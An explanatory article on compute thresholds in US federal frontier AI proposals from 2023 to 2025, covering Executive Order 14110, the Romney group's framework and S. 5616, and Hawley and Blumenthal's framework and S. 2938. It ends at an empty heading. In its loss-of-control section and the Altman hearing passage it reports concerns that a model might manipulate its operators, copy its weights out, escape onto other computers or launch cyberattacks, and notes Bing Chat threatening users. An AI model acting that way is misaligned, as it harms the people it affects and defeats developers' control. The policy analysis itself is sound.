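# Compute tiers in proposed US federal frontier AI legislation, 2023 to 2025

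## What is a compute tier, and where did the figure of 10^26 operations come from?

Compute tiers are used to decide which artificial intelligence models a law should regulate. Lawmakers pick an amount of computing, called a compute threshold, and a developer who uses more than that to train a model takes on legal duties, such as reporting the model to the government, testing it for dangerous abilities or getting a licence before release. Thresholds divide models into tiers. A law with one threshold has two tiers, regulated and unregulated, and a law with several can impose heavier duties at each higher tier.

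Between 2023 and 2025, US senators and advocacy groups drafted federal rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of these proposals. The number they used most often was 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeroes. It entered federal policy through an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, and it remained in use after the order ended.

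### Operations, totals and speeds

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training. The computer repeatedly runs text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes.

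That count is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week and would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, operations per second correspond to the car's speed.

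Journalists have confused total operations with operations per second. One version of an Associated Press story from September 2024, KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, gave the federal threshold as 10^26 operations per second. Another version, the Murphy Institute's *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, correctly gave it as a total. A machine that performed 10^26 operations per second would be a million times faster than the computing clusters that Biden's order singled out for reporting.

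### From a model's size to its training compute

Nobody counts the operations one at a time. For the kind of model behind chatbots, engineers multiply three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds another four.

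Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has a published size of 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Six times 4.05 × 10^11 times 1.56 × 10^13 is about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of 10^26, so one of the largest openly available models of its year fell below the threshold. To reach 10^26, Meta would have needed about 1.07 trillion parameters with the same text, about 41 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters, or some 60 percent more of both, roughly 660 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens.

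The rule is approximate. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. Deciding which training to count is harder. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text and then refine it, for instance by fine-tuning it on narrower data or rewarding good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known relationship between compute and performance is based on pre-training and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total. The European Union's AI Act counts everything that improves the model before release, including generating synthetic data. Developers now use far more compute for refinement than they did in 2024, so the choice of method can determine whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

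Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, roughly estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of about 2,000 trillion operations per second, running at 40 percent of that peak and renting for $2 an hour. At that speed, the run takes 34.7 million chip-hours. His peak speed is for 8-bit arithmetic. Developers who trained in 16-bit arithmetic, which was more common at the time, would have had half the speed and paid about twice as much. The estimate also excludes salaries, data and failed experiments.

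### Why lawmakers wanted a number of this kind

Developers need to be able to tell whether a law about dangerous models applies to them, ideally before the model exists. Compute is a good measure for this because developers plan the compute of a large training run carefully, for technical and financial reasons, as Markus Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), though the final figure is certain only when the run ends. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning how the model works.

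Compute also correlates with ability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as the compute used to train it grows, a pattern they call scaling laws. Practical skills improve too, though less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions got almost every sum wrong, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations.

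Finally, large runs are expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds, but only as a first filter to identify the models a regulator should examine. Closer testing would then determine the safeguards. Critics doubt that compute tracks risk well enough even for this first filter.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2, in the Federal Register (2023), instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The phrase covers broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security or public health. Companies had to report three kinds of information:

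- training activities, current or planned, and the security around them;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

The Secretary was to define which models and clusters the duty covered, and to update the definition regularly. Until then, interim figures applied.

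The figure was 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as genes or proteins. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*. That is about 1/318 of the general threshold, but about three times the threshold for biological models.

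The order's threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations, the general threshold for models. No real cluster holds its peak for that long. At the 40 percent of peak that Clark assumed, the run would take about 29 days, so the order covered clusters that could complete a reportable training run in roughly a month.

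Morrison Foerster equated a cluster of this kind with around 50,000 H100 chips, which is probably too few. The firm used the chip's advertised 16-bit speed, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeroes in its calculations. Clark notes that this feature generally does not matter for training. Without it, the cluster would need closer to 100,000 chips.

The order also used 10^26 in a provision on American cloud companies with foreign customers. That provision covered a training run only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second. Only the cloud provision combined these two conditions, and developers reporting their own models had to consider only the total number of operations. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, mistakenly applies both conditions to the order's model threshold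 as a whole.

These provisions only required companies to report. The order contained no licence and no express power to stop a release. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. A former general counsel of the US Air Force called even this use of the Act "very aggressive" in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023). In the same article, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, said nobody knew what would happen if a company reported a failed safety test. She thought the order left it to Congress to give the policy a firmer basis.

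A president can also rescind an executive order at any time. Donald Trump rescinded this one through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If the duty had been in a statute, Congress would have had to pass another law to remove it.

### Why 10^26?

The order doesn't explain the number, and the closest thing to an explanation from its drafters is second-hand. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, attended a briefing before the order came out. He told Henshall that an administration official said there that the threshold was meant to exclude the models of the day and likely cover the next generation of leading ones.

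Estimates from the research group Epoch AI fit that account. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, the most capable public model in late 2023, had used about a fifth of 10^26 operations. It also found that the training compute of AI models was doubling every six months. At that rate, compute would grow fivefold in about fourteen months. So the drafters seem to have chosen the number because it was just above what the industry had reached. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations, and Scharre said that experts did not yet know how to define a sufficiently dangerous model.

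*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, had already used the figure, only as an example, in describing a simple way to define models that might have dangerous capabilities. The paper acknowledged that any definition would probably include some harmless models, and that a developer could release a model below the threshold for someone else to train past it. It is not clear whether the White House took the figure from the paper.

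*Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the threshold arbitrary. That is fair, but it was a sensible choice for a government that wanted early notice of new models and no fight over products already on the market. The order also set the number only as a temporary threshold.

The figure of 10^26 operations had nonetheless become a standard threshold for additional scrutiny by 2025, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). California and New York both use it in their frontier AI laws (Sexton, 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*), while the European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25.

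### Frameworks, drafts and bills

The federal proposals came in several legal forms, most of which cannot become law as they stand. A legislative framework is a statement by lawmakers of what a bill should contain. It has no legal text, and nobody votes on it. A discussion draft has legal text, which a lawmaker circulates for comment before deciding whether to introduce it. Model legislation is also a complete bill text, but an outside group writes it and hopes that a member of Congress will adopt it or borrow from it. A bill is a text that a member has formally introduced, and the legislative process begins only with that introduction.

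A new Senate bill receives a number and goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee may hold hearings. If the chair agrees, it then holds a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to report the bill (send it to the full Senate). The majority leader largely decides which reported bills reach the floor. Unless every senator consents to move ahead, supporters usually need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, then a simple majority to pass the bill. The House must pass the same text. The president then signs the bill or vetoes it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

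Most bills never leave committee. Any unfinished bill expires when a two-year Congress ends, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next one. The 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and the 119th ends on January 3, 2027.

The main proposals of the period, by date:

- September 2023: Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley
- March 2024: *Defense in Depth* action plan, Gladstone AI
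- April 2024: Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, Center for AI Policy
- April 2024: Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King
- October 2024: *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI
- December 2024: Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, Senator Romney and colleagues
- September 2025: Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal

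## What would the Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposals have required above 10^26 operations?

Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine) took the threshold in Biden's order and attached heavier duties to it. In April 2024 they published a framework that would have required developers to get a government licence before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill they introduced that December replaced the licence with testing by the developers themselves, who would have sent the results to the Department of Commerce. An official there could have chosen to review a model and could have blocked its release.

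### The April 2024 framework

The senators published the two-page framework alongside a letter to the leaders of the Senate's working group on AI. The letter, meant "to start a dialogue", appears in full in the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). The senators invited comments until May 17, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

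The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (archived by AGORA, 2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either broadly capable and general-purpose, or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A chatbot trained with that much compute would have been covered, but a weather-forecasting model would not, so its developer would have had no obligations under the framework.

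The senators' framework omitted the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, even though it put biological weapons first among its concerns. The order's reporting duty covered a protein-design model trained with 10^24 operations, but the framework would not have.

The proposals would have required developers to notify the oversight body before training a model above the threshold. During development, developers would have had to build in safeguards against four "extreme risks" (biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear) and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent the model from being stolen or leaked before release. The oversight body might also have required reports on the safeguards and cybersecurity. To release the model, developers would have needed to pass an evaluation and obtain a licence. The evaluation would have considered only the safeguards against the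 four risks, so a regulator could not have refused a licence because a model was biased or threatened people's jobs.

The licence would have had tiers based on risk. A low-risk model could get a licence for open-source release, which lets anyone download the weights and run or alter the model. A riskier model could get a licence only for vetted customers or for limited public use. Compute didn't affect the tier once a model had crossed the threshold, so a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have gone through the same evaluation as one trained with 10^28. The document doesn't explain how an evaluator would tell low risk from high.

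Nor did the senators choose a regulator. They offered four candidates:

- a new interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks;
- the Department of Commerce, which contains both the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the bureau that runs export controls;
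- the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with supercomputers and classified information;
- an entirely new agency.

### The senators' reasons

The letter relies mainly on warnings from officials and early experiments. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory told a Senate committee in September 2023 that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. Witnesses at another hearing that month said the government might lack the legal authority to respond. The letter also cited work by the RAND Corporation, Gryphon Scientific and others, who found that certain models could give answers useful for making biological weapons. In one red-teaming exercise, a chatbot produced instructions for a dirty bomb.

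The senators conceded that a determined person, especially one with some expertise, could already find much of this information online. They worried about a single tool that collects it and provides it to a non-expert in response to simple prompts.

None of the evidence in the letter shows that the danger begins at 10^26 operations. The experiments used existing models, and even GPT-4 was trained with well under that amount. The framework covered models that, in the sponsors' words, were "still yet to be developed". The senators reasoned, plausibly, that if current models gave a little help with weapons, much larger ones might give a lot. The framework justifies the threshold only by citing Biden's order, and says that officials would re-evaluate it regularly.

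A high threshold also suited the senators' other aim of protecting the American lead in AI and keeping the market open to new companies. In their letter, they asked Congress to consider a permanent framework, and a statute could go further than Biden's order, which only required reports. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reports that Romney told a reporter in June 2024 that the United States had taken no regulatory action to restrict conduct that could lead to existential or other serious consequences.

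Reactions to the licence were divided. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, described the framework in its *AI Safety Newsletter* as mandatory licensing and said it would establish "serious safeguards". In the same issue, it argued that voluntary promises were too fragile, citing a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the British government's AI Safety Institute access to their models before release. Readers questioned whether the companies had ever firmly promised that access.

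IBM opposed licensing of any kind. Chris Padilla, its head of government affairs, told reporters that the government should instead make developers and users of AI legally liable for the harm they cause, and leave enforcement to the courts. He also argued that a large community of outside developers inspecting an open model would be better at finding dangers than one company checking its own product. Liability has a weakness against the risks the senators had in mind, because a court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a pandemic. IBM argued that such fears were overblown. Its chief privacy and trust officer had told a Senate briefing that she did not consider AI an existential risk, Roll Call reported.

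### What changed in the bill

On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

| | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations, and general-purpose or meant for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work | Much the same, with radioactive materials added, and accessible to users in the United States |
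| Before training | Notice to the oversight body | No notice |
| Before release | Evaluation and a licence | The developer's own evaluation, and notice to Commerce |
| If the government does nothing | The developer cannot release the model | The developer can release the model |
| Limits on how widely to share | Tiered licence | None; officials can only prohibit release or leave it alone |
| Oversight body | Four candidates | A new office in Commerce |
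| Penalties | None specified | Fines and prison |

The most important change is that a model could go ahead if the government did nothing. A licensing agency can hold up a model by being slow. To block a model under the bill, an official had to open a review, find a danger and issue a prohibition, all within a deadline.

The sponsors' announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan), does not explain why the licence was dropped. In it, Moran says the group had received feedback from the technology industry, the government and others. The announcement also promises a "presumption of approval", but that phrase does not appear in the bill, and no clause tells officials to favour release in a doubtful case. The bill favours developers more practically by not requiring them to get approval.

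The definition's new third condition, that users in the United States can access the model, is awkward because nobody outside the company can use a model during training. A developer could therefore have argued that the bill did not cover its model until release, when it would have been too late to carry out the duties required before release. The drafters can't have intended this, since they defined a developer to include a person who takes steps to start a training run. They probably wanted to cover foreign models offered to Americans and exclude models with no American users.

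The same definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. Read literally, it would have applied to a small firm that downloaded an open model trained above the threshold, fine-tuned it and published the result. The firm would have had to run the evaluation and notify Commerce, even if it had used very little computing itself. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the bill's statement that new requirements should not keep new companies out of the market.

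Commerce would have had 180 days from enactment to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to run the system. The office's head would have been a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary of Commerce with national security experience. Eight named departments and agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The Under Secretary could also have appointed up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay, which would have made it easier to compete with AI companies for engineers.

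The bill authorised $50 million for the office, but Congress would have had to provide the money through a separate spending law. The sum is less than the $69 million that Clark estimated a single training run of 10^26 operations would cost.

Like the framework, the bill would also have placed duties on other businesses. Cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips would have had to check their foreign customers, and owners of very large data centres would have had to report the centres' locations.

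### One model, from training to release

Suppose the bill's rules were in force and a company planned to train a general-purpose model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, then sell access to it in the United States. Training would take 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which puts the model over the threshold.

The April framework would have required the company to notify the government at this stage. Under the bill, it can start training without telling anyone, but it must follow two sets of standards during development. The first covers red-teaming and other ways of reducing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, including through the choice of training data. The second covers cybersecurity, especially the protection of the model's weights. The company must report to the Under Secretary on how it applies both. The government might first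 learn of the model from these reports, but the bill doesn't say when they are due.

After training, the company runs an evaluation that the Under Secretary has designed, which the sponsors called a "take-home test". It must measure whether the model can produce outputs that raise any of the five risks above a "baseline risk", which the bill defines as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered model. The bill leaves the method to the Under Secretary, who could, for example, have the company give two groups of volunteers the same planning task and let only one group use the model.

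The baseline addresses the point the senators had conceded in April, because a model that only repeats what anyone can find in a library adds nothing to it. The baseline excludes every covered model, not just the one under test, so the company cannot defend its model by showing that a rival's covered model already gives the same help. It can, however, point to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. As those models improve, the baseline rises, and the company's unchanged model looks safer by comparison.

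The company then sends the Under Secretary a written notice with its results. The Under Secretary "may initiate" a review, but if there is none, the company has met its duties and can release the model.

If there is one, officials score the results against a standard rubric and decide whether the company has done enough to reduce the five risks. They can demand further materials but don't have to test the model themselves. They have 90 days from the day the Under Secretary accepts the notice, but the bill sets no deadline for accepting it.

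Suppose the review goes badly. The Under Secretary can prohibit deployment after finding that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, and has five days from the end of the review to tell the company and must explain the decision. The company can then fix the model and request a second review, which the office must carry out within another 90 days. It can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to decide. If the company used both routes, one after the other, and every official took the full time, the process would last 280 days from acceptance of the notice:

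- first review and decision: 95 days
- second review and decision: 95 days
- appeal: 90 days

A person who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison. Breaking any rule in the bill, including the duties to test and to notify, would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. By Clark's estimate, 69 days of maximum fines would equal the cost of training a model at the threshold. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the law.

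### Could a company release its model during the review?

As written, the U.S. Senate bill would allow a company to release a model the same day it sends the required notice. Section 8 requires the company to evaluate the model and send the notice, but sets no waiting period. Section 9 bars deployment only after the Under Secretary has prohibited it.

Regulations might have closed the gap. The Under Secretary would have had to write rules for evaluations and reviews within a year of enactment, and the Secretary of Commerce could have set timelines for the developer's duties. A rule requiring notice 90 days before release would probably have been enough. The senators may have expected one, since their announcement describes a 90-day review window and compares the process to CFIUS. But they left the decision to officials, and a later administration could have chosen a short waiting period or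 none.

A late prohibition could still work if a company serves its model over the internet, because the bill's definition of "deploy" includes providing access, and the company can switch access off. But if the company publishes the weights, people will have copies that an order cannot recall.

The text has a similar gap for companies that never send a notice. The Under Secretary could have opened a first review only after receiving a notice, and could have prohibited a model only after a review. A company that sent no notice would have risked the daily fine and a lawsuit from the Attorney General, but the Under Secretary would have had no express power to review or prohibit its model. Without a prohibition, the prison sentence could not have applied.

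### Loss of control

Both proposals mainly addressed the risk that people might use a model to do harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit in Berkeley, objected to this focus in its comments on the framework. It called the framework "an excellent first step" but wanted it to also cover the danger that developers might lose control of the model itself.

Its argument starts from the fact that developers understand little about how their models work internally and cannot reliably predict their behavior. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, which Microsoft had not intended. The harm was small because the system could do little beyond writing text. MIRI expected such failures to become far more serious as models gained abilities and acted more independently. A model might launch a cyberattack to obtain resources, copy its weights to another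 computer, or manipulate its operators. OpenAI and Anthropic already listed such risks in their safety policies.

If MIRI is right, a check just before release comes too late. Members of the public can misuse a model only after they get access to it, but a model that acts against its developer's wishes could do damage during training or internal use. MIRI therefore asked for tests of model autonomy during development as well as before release, though it admitted that these would be hard to design. Unlike a misuse test, which measures what a person can get from a model, an autonomy test has to cover everything the model could do, and researchers have no reliable way to confirm that they have found all its abilities.

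S. 5616 did little to meet this objection. It expressly barred the Under Secretary from requiring evaluations for any risk beyond the five listed. The office would only have studied "unforeseen challenges and new risks", with a first report to Congress due within three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, described it as a safeguard against both "misuse and misalignment" of models (MacKenzie, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and no duty in the bill addresses it directly.

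There is still some overlap. A model that attacked computer systems on its own initiative would pose a cyber risk, and the bill doesn't require a human to be behind the attack. But the baseline measures what a person can do, so an evaluation built around it would tend to test for help given to people. The security standards might also have helped. MIRI thought that measures against weight theft would, at least at first, make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the developer's systems. But a company could have used a model internally indefinitely without running the evaluation, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody.

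The bill did not adopt MIRI's other requests either. MIRI wanted outside audits because companies should not be "grading their own homework", but the bill let developers run the test themselves. MIRI also asked for a regulator with the power to change the threshold quickly, but under the bill Commerce could only recommend changes to Congress, at least every two years.

### Support for the bill, and the case for open models

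The sponsors presented the bill as a national security measure that would also keep American companies ahead. Hassan mentioned terrorists and criminal organisations, while Moran mentioned keeping a competitive edge over adversaries. Romney again called the text a starting point, this time for Congress and the incoming Trump administration. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw it as a bipartisan base for the next Congress to work from and warned against waiting until the last minute to address the problem.

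The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had published its own model legislation in April, was the most enthusiastic. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said the bill would provide a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation". He credited the fines and prison terms for the security, and the 90-day deadline and a presumption of approval, which is missing from the bill's text, for protecting innovation.

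His claim about cost is also hard to judge, because the cost would have depended on a test that nobody had designed and on whether officials made companies wait for the result. A company that had to wait would have waited 95 days for a full review and decision, about half the time that AI training compute was taking to double, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

The April framework posed a greater risk to developers of open models. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) criticised proposals to license only low-risk frontier models for open release, and quoted the framework's wording as an example. It argued that such rules favour companies that keep their weights private. Those companies can more easily satisfy a regulator because they can monitor users, filter requests and cut off abusers.

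The quoted rule appeared only in the framework, although the commentary describes it as something Congress had "repeatedly introduced". S. 5616 dropped the tiered licence. The objection still applies to the bill, because a reviewer had to decide whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and users of an open model can remove many of them. MIRI agreed that safeguards can be removed but drew the opposite conclusion. It wanted regulators to judge an open model as if it had received no safety training, because further fine-tuning can undo that training quickly and cheaply. An open model with dangerous knowledge would almost certainly fail such a review.

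The two sides disagreed less about procedure than about principle. If regulation proved necessary, the AI Frontiers commentary would accept requiring frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with a government testing body and document their decision. This is roughly what S. 5616 proposed, except that the testers would be independent and the government could not prohibit a release.

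## How did Hawley and Blumenthal move from licensing in 2023 to mandatory evaluation in 2025?

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) proposed government licences for advanced AI in September 2023, seven months before the Romney group did. Their framework set no compute threshold. The bill they introduced in September 2025, S. 2938, would instead require developers above a threshold of 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. They would not need a licence and could release a model whatever the tests found.

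### The 2023 framework

Hawley and Blumenthal announced the framework on September 8, 2023, when Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that handles technology and Hawley was its senior Republican. Blumenthal called it the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

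The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (archived by AGORA, 2023) begins with licensing and also covers liability, exports, transparency and consumer protection. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, would have had to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could have audited applicants. The senators also suggested giving enforcement powers to state attorneys general.

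The example of GPT-4 is the only guide to what "sophisticated" means. A company with a slightly weaker model couldn't have told whether it needed a licence, and neither could a company with a much smaller model that performed just as well. As cheaper models caught up with GPT-4, more and more companies would have needed a licence unless someone raised the standard for "sophisticated".

GPT-4 also falls below the threshold that Biden's order set a month later. The senators therefore wanted to license a model already on the market that the White House's threshold excluded.

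Licensing high-risk uses is also difficult because a developer may not know or control what customers do with its model, and so may not know that it needs a licence. A threshold of 10^26 operations would not identify all such models, because a facial-recognition model needs far fewer.

The framework also leaves open what the licence would permit. It refers both to companies seeking licences and to the registration of information about models, so a licence might have covered a company, a single model or both. A company might have needed it before training or only before release. A licensed company would have had to maintain a testing programme, but the framework doesn't mention any result that a model had to achieve. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that the government would have to define safety, responsibility and harm before it could license anyone, and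 suggested starting with CSET's own work on a database of past AI incidents.

### Where the idea of a licence came from

On May 16, 2023, the subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power. People can't simply build a nuclear plant, he said, because a commission controls how they do it. He asked whether AI tools should need a licence too, and Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

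Altman gave more detail when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness to propose rules in plain English. He wanted a new agency that would license any work above "a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

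Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia then asked which systems such a law should cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, but it would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* records his two examples, the ability to influence people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. The September framework used neither a compute threshold nor a list of abilities.

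Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that this would work, since people can use the same tool to write a joke or commit election fraud. The framework's two categories, general-purpose models and high-risk uses, match the two sides of this argument.

Hirono was also unsure about licensing, because she couldn't picture a scheme for something so vast. Altman answered that the licence was meant for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time. The senators named GPT-4, which went further than he had asked.

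Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for new medicines. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which rules become so burdensome that only large companies can comply. His worry was reasonable, since Altman, the head of a leading company, was asking for licences. Altman responded that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and a few others, leaving room for start-ups and open-source developers. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, was more concerned about enforcement. He told the witnesses that any new agency would fail without money and scientific expertise: "you guys will run circles around 'em."

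By the next hearing, on July 25, he had concluded that some kind of agency was necessary. In the hearing record, *Oversight of A.I.* (U.S. Senate, 2024), he lists a licensing regime for high-risk AI development among the ideas gaining support in both parties. He welcomed the voluntary safety commitments that seven companies had just made at the White House, but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

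Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported the framework at a hearing four days after its release. "You can't drive a car until you get a license," he said, and he thought a company should have to meet a similar requirement before offering an advanced model. But he did not want one agency to do everything, and thought the FDA, for example, should still approve drugs. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, accepted that AI in high-risk sectors could need licences but dismissed uncontrollable general intelligence as science fiction. He also argued that no country controls a chokepoint in AI development, so safety rules would need international cooperation to work. Both men's testimony is in the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025).

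Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley introduced no licensing bill that year. At a later hearing with AI insiders, Blumenthal still named licensing among the framework's principles (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*).

### What S. 2938 would require

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025, would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to enact it.

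Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Energy would set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Its staff would run standardised, classified tests to estimate how likely a system is to cause various harms. Red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to get past the system's safeguards. Where feasible, outside groups would also assess systems. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks, and the staff would recommend ways to contain them.

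Developers would have to participate in the programme and give the Secretary, on request, the material needed to run it. This could include the system's code, training data, weights and details of how the developer designed and trained it. Nobody could release a covered system without complying with both duties.

S. 2938 would fine anyone who broke these rules at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum in the Romney group's bill, S. 5616. S. 2938 has no prison sentence, but its fine has no upper limit and no lower rate for small companies or minor lapses. A developer who answered a request 30 days late would owe at least $30 million. The bill doesn't specify who would impose the fine or how a developer could contest it.

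The programme's other purpose, advising Congress, partly explains what happened to the licence. The bill's stated aim is to ensure that Congress bases its regulatory decisions on test results. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Hawley and Blumenthal had therefore put off the decision on licensing until the government had tested some systems.

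If the department used its full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have only 270 days left to hire testers, examine systems and write its first plan. Besides licensing, the plan must cover ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and rules that can adapt to more efficient algorithms. It must also suggest any new agency or funding that permanent oversight might need.

The department would also have to help Congress judge whether AI could reach "artificial superintelligence". The bill defines this as AI that can pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. If such AI seemed likely, the programme's staff would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

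### A ban without a pass mark

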